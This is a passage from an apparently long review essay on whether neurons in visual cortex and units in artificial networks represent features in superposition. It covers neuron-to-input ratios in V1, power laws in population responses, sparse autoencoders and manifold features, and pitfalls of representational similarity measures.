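for which it needs neurons that respond to the sum and to the difference. A four-neuron network trained to multiply learned roughly this method. Someone who varied *x* and *y* separately would find that its neurons respond to both and might suspect superposition, although the problem has exactly two dimensions.

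Other codes are not linear. In *y* = *Az*, doubling all the activity should mean that the same features are present at twice the strength, but the essay cites an experiment on InceptionV1 in which scaling one layer's activity changed the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". A network could also number its inputs in binary, like the four-neuron code for sixteen coloured shapes, and no neuron or direction would have to correspond to a feature. The essay describes such codes as unlikely to arise in training, except perhaps when a network has to memorise a lot of unrelated data. In cortex, mixed responses can also come from recordings that pool the activity of several neurons.

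None of this makes superposition improbable. The essay still predicts that it causes a substantial fraction of the mixed responses in artificial networks, and Klindt and colleagues claim only that their findings are consistent with it. The best argument for a stronger claim is that if natural images contain many more useful features than a system has units, the system must either share units between features or leave features out. For the brain, this argument depends on the claim that neurons are scarce relative to useful features.

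### How scarce neurons are in visual cortex

Recordings can't show that the brain has fewer neurons than features, because they include only the neurons that the experimenter managed to record. If an electrode misses the third neuron in the example with cats, cars and horses, the two recorded neurons carry three features and so meet the definition of superposition, even though the animal has as many neurons as features.

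The same happens on a larger scale. Suppose an area has *N* neurons and *N* features, and the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at random angles to the neurons. An experimenter who records *m* of the neurons sees only part of each direction, and these parts do overlap. Their average squared overlap is about

(1/*m*)(1 − *m*/*N*).

If the area instead represented many more than *N* features along random directions, the figure would be about 1/*m*. For 159 neurons out of a million, the two values differ by less than 0.02%. The typical overlap is about 0.08 in both cases, so measuring overlap in 159 neurons could not distinguish between them.

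A small sample can still rule out a code in which every neuron in the area represents one feature of its own, because each recorded neuron would then represent only one feature. Mixed selectivity in well-isolated neurons is therefore evidence against such a code, provided the experimenter has chosen the right features. It doesn't show whether the area represents more features than it has neurons.

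Anatomy gives some idea of that, at least for V1. Stevens (2001) compared V1 with the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay that passes signals from the eyes to V1, in 23 primate species. The number of V1 neurons grows as the 3/2 power of the number of LGN neurons. Humans have 356 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, and tarsiers, which have the smallest brains in the sample, have 87.

These figures are estimates from brain volumes and cell densities, and other sources imply lower values. Mazade and Alonso (2017), in *Thalamocortical Processing in Vision*, report that about 3.4 million LGN fibres enter human V1, spread over 2,400 square millimetres. At the density Stevens uses, 195,000 neurons under each square millimetre, that is about 140 V1 neurons per fibre.

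*A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* (Coen-Cagli, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2017) does the calculation for macaques, using an image one degree wide and high, slightly off the centre of gaze. The image activates about 9,000 LGN neurons and 150,000 to 360,000 relevant V1 neurons, or 17 to 40 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron. This ratio is lower partly because the count includes only V1 neurons that send signals on to other cortical areas. The lower end also leaves out neurons that are poorly tuned to orientation or may be silent.

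By all these estimates, V1 has many more neurons than inputs, and Stevens's explanation for the expansion is nearly the opposite of superposition. If an animal has *n* LGN neurons, its resolution along a line in the image grows as √*n*. To represent the angle of an edge equally finely at each of *n* positions, V1 needs about √*n* neurons per position, or *n*^(3/2) in total. The argument assumes that each small range of angles has its own neurons, so that which neuron fires indicates the angle. The measured exponent, 1.54 ± 0.07, fits this well, though other explanations could predict a similar value.

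One could object that the comparison should be with features rather than inputs. A feature can be any function of the inputs, so 9,000 inputs could support any number of features. V1 also represents colour, motion and which eye a signal came from, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Still, V1 isn't a bottleneck, so it lacks the most obvious reason to compress anything. Scarcity is more plausible in IT cortex, where the possible features include all the objects an animal might recognise, but these estimates don't cover IT.

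### What the dimensionality of responses adds

Another approach is to measure how much of its activation space a population uses. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while the mice viewed about 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. The activity was high-dimensional, and the variance along the *n*th principal component fell as 1/*n*. This pattern persisted after the researchers removed a similar falloff from the images themselves.

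They interpret this as a compromise. A code carries the most information if its activity varies equally in every dimension, but then a tiny change in the image could produce a completely different pattern of activity. For similar images to produce similar activity, the variance must fall at least about as fast as 1/*n*, so a code at that limit is as efficient as it can be while remaining smooth.

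Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed the recordings and disagree with Stringer and colleagues. In simulations, the original method underestimated how fast the variance falls, because noise can tilt the estimated components away from the true ones. With a new estimator, they found that the variance falls slowly over the first components and then about 20% more steeply than 1/*n*. About ten components account for roughly 30% of the variance, which is nearly the same share as under a pure 1/*n* law over 10,000 components. The correction therefore seems to matter mostly for the later components, which carry less variance than the original analysis found.

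Neither result can show that features outnumber neurons, because the number of dimensions can never exceed the number of neurons. The shape of the curve is slightly more informative. If a population packed a great many equally strong features into random directions, the variance would be nearly the same in every dimension, and it clearly isn't. Superposed features of unequal strength could still produce the decline, though, and Klindt and colleagues report the same power law in an image network, the kind of system for which researchers first proposed superposition. Rare features are the best candidates for superposition, but 2,800 images reveal little about features that appear in one image in ten thousand.

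Pospisil and Pillow also found that standard models of V1 fail to explain several of the strongest components, although many neurons share them. They call the tuning behind these components highly redundant. Repeating the same signal across many neurons doesn't appear to be a sparing use of them, but some repetition may be needed for reliability because neurons are noisy. If it took 100 neurons to read a feature reliably, the 360,000 neurons in the macaque estimate could represent only 3,600 features without sharing. Estimating how scarce neurons are therefore requires knowing how reliable each feature has to be.

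### How many features a dictionary finds

Fitting a sparse autoencoder and counting its latent variables cannot replace these indirect arguments. The experimenter chooses the number of latent variables, and a second training run may produce different ones, as Colin and colleagues found in vision transformers.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose an explanation for this instability. A sparse autoencoder treats each feature as a straight direction, along which activity grows as the feature gets stronger. But some features vary continuously and trace out a curve or surface, called a manifold. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. When the researchers moved the activity gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's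 output also changed gradually, so the curve affects what the model does.

The angle of an edge is an obvious visual counterpart. An edge at 180 degrees looks the same as one at 0 degrees, so angles naturally form a circle. Two units can represent an angle *θ* with the responses

*y*₁ = cos 2*θ* and *y*₂ = sin 2*θ*.

Suppose an autoencoder with eight latent variables, only one of which can be active at a time, learns to reconstruct these responses. It will spread eight directions around the circle, and each latent variable will respond to a range of 22.5 degrees. The largest reconstruction error will be 38% of the length of the original activity vector. With 16 latent variables, each covers 11.25 degrees, and the largest error falls to 20%. Another training run could place the ranges elsewhere and reconstruct the responses equally well.

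The two units encode one property, the angle, which needs exactly two dimensions. Yet the first autoencoder seems to have found eight features in them, and the second 16, so both results look like superposition. The larger autoencoder also rebuilds the activity better, which might mislead an experimenter into thinking the extra features are real. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting dimensions. They define superposition as occurring when the features together need more dimensions than there are units. Here the features need two dimensions and there are two units, so this definition does not count the result as superposition.

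Bhalla and colleagues use the term *tiling* when latent variables each cover part of a curve in this way. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, and the V1 code that Stevens describes is an example. Tiling makes the original question harder to state for V1. If an edge at 30 degrees and an edge at 31 degrees are separate features, V1 has as many features as we choose to distinguish, and superposition is true almost by definition. If the angle is one feature with two dimensions, V1 may have more neurons than it needs.

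Different dictionaries can still describe the same structure. If two autoencoders divide the same circle differently, one can compare the space that each autoencoder's latent variables span together instead of matching the variables one by one. On synthetic data with known curves, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the curves by grouping latent variables that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They warn that this is less reliable when latent variables are themselves mixed. Their evidence for curved features in a trained network comes from a language model, so it is unclear how much of the instability in image networks comes from autoencoders dividing curved features differently.

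### Similar scores from different features

Regardless of superposition, two systems can also appear similar because the different features they use happen to occur together in the test images. If most photographs of animals contain grass, a latent variable for grass will correlate with a voxel that responds to animals.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) added a small patch to images that another team had shown to macaques. The patch's position depended on the object's category. In one version, categories that produced similar activity in IT cortex had patches in similar positions. The researchers trained networks on these images until the networks relied entirely on the patch and classified images at about chance level without it.

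On images with patches, the networks trained on this version had RSA scores with IT cortex as high as those of a network trained normally on photographs. A network that detects only the position of a patch can therefore score as high on this measure as one that recognises objects. When the patch positions were unrelated to the IT responses, the scores were much lower.

Dujmović and colleagues placed the patches deliberately to get this result, and ordinary photographs may contain nothing similar. They answer that natural categories form hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses only texture could group images in much the same way as a system that uses shape.

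The experiment also suggests a way to check for confounds, since the patch networks' scores dropped when the images no longer contained patches. Researchers who suspect a confound can test with images that remove it, and a shared feature should still appear. When Fang and colleagues did this by showing food on a white background, the preference for food disappeared.

Regression scores should be interpreted with the same care. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argue from a controlled experiment on the same macaque data that how well a network predicts IT activity is not a good measure of alignment. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) questions a similar assumption, that the network whose fitted responses best predict behaviour is the best model of how the behaviour arises. The Transmitter's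 *Mind over metrics* adds that prediction is asymmetric, so predictive accuracy can't simply be treated as similarity.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as when Khosla and Williams found that soft matching separated networks that regression scored about equally. Some measures also fail in conditions that are common in neuroscience. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), standard CKA becomes unreliable when units greatly outnumber images. A simple case shows why. Suppose two systems of *m* units produce nothing but independent noise in response to *d* images. Each image is still perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonals of the two similarity tables agree, and the expected score is about

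*m*/(*m* + *d*).

With 10,000 units and 100 images, two unrelated systems score 0.99. RSA does not have this error because it compares only pairs of different images.

Researchers have suggested using outside evidence to choose between similarity measures. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that systems that behave differently should also get different similarity scores. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex, and found that those that compare responses directly, rather than comparing similarities between images, did so most consistently across people. Both criteria help identify a useful measure, but a measure could satisfy either one and still respond to a mixture of what two systems represent and how they arrange it.

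### An image network as the judge of brain cells

The interpretability index is biased when Klindt and colleagues apply it to the brain, because it relies on LPIPS, which compares whole images in the way an image network does. Suppose a neuron responds to a curved brown surface, whether on a bird's neck or a vase. The images that activate it most share that feature, but LPIPS may score them as dissimilar because everything else in them differs. A K-means group contains images that produce similar activity across the whole population. These images are more likely to be alike as a whole, and so to score as similar.

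Single neurons would then get lower scores than clusters even if each neuron represented only one thing. This is a serious possibility, because Wang and Ponce found pairs of dissimilar images that share a local detail and drive the same recording site. The index can't distinguish a neuron with two unrelated preferences from one with a single preference that LPIPS doesn't capture.

Klindt and colleagues' measure is also least well supported for the kind of response in their monkey data. Their program agreed best with human choices in the early layers of an image network, but researchers usually compare IT cortex with late layers.

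Clusters also did better than single sites in the face-cell data when the program compared images only by average colour or by category label. Neither measure uses an image network, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of LPIPS. But average colour and category also describe whole images, so, like LPIPS, they miss local features.

Human judges could remove much of the doubt if they saw the images with the relevant region marked, as in the clicking task that Colin and colleagues used for vision transformers. Willeke and colleagues, and Gondur and colleagues, have already asked people to judge images chosen for V4 neurons. Researchers could do the same for combinations of neurons, with random combinations as a baseline.

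### What a stronger test would need

Many parts of a better experiment already exist, but in separate studies. Wasserman and colleagues chose their components on one half of the data and scored them on the other, and Khosla and Williams supplied the rotation test. Both the Natural Scenes Dataset and the mouse recordings include repeated presentations of each image, which are needed to match neurons and combinations for reliability. Researchers could combine these controls on existing data to test whether better directions are more than an effect of noise or selection, but this would not show whether neurons are scarce.

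For that, the fraction of neurons recorded matters more than the number. In the idealised calculation above, when *m* of *N* neurons are sampled, the squared overlap between features in a code without superposition is 1 − *m*/*N* times its value under random superposition. Recording 1% of the neurons therefore lowers the overlap by only 1%, which would be hopeless to detect, while recording half of them lowers it by 50%. Recordings of 10,000 neurons exist for mouse V1, but by the macaque estimate, that would be only about 3% of the relevant neurons for a single square degree of the image. Recording nearly every cell in a very small region or brain would work better, provided one can tell which features those cells represent.

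Counting features needs equal care. One could train autoencoders of several sizes from several starting points, keep only the groups of latent variables that recur, and add up the dimensions that these groups need. Before applying this method to a brain, one should test it on artificial networks whose features are known, some with superposition and some without, after discarding most of their units and adding realistic noise. The toy networks of Longon and colleagues and the simulations of Liu and colleagues would be a good start. If the method can't distinguish networks with superposition from those without it, its results on cortex would be weak evidence.

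Even a reliable count would only describe what an experimenter can read from the activity. To find out whether the brain uses a direction, experimenters have to change the activity along it and measure the effect. This is routine in networks, and Bhalla and colleagues did it when they moved activity from the representation of one day of the week to another. In mice, experimenters can use light to excite chosen groups of cells, but moving activity along an arbitrary direction is harder because they must raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others by set amounts. The control would be an equally large change in a random direction. None of the cortical studies of superposition discussed here included such an experiment.

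Stimulation could also avoid the sampling problem, because an animal's behaviour depends on all the neurons, not only the recorded ones. In the triangle code for faces, wheels and lettering, stimulating the face and wheel directions together produces exactly the opposite of the activity for lettering. If the brain used such a code, the animal should become worse at detecting lettering, whereas if the directions were perpendicular, its detection of lettering should be unaffected. A specific error, predicted in advance from the measured overlap between directions, would be hard to explain without interference. A general loss of accuracy would be much less convincing, since crowded images and limited attention cause that too.
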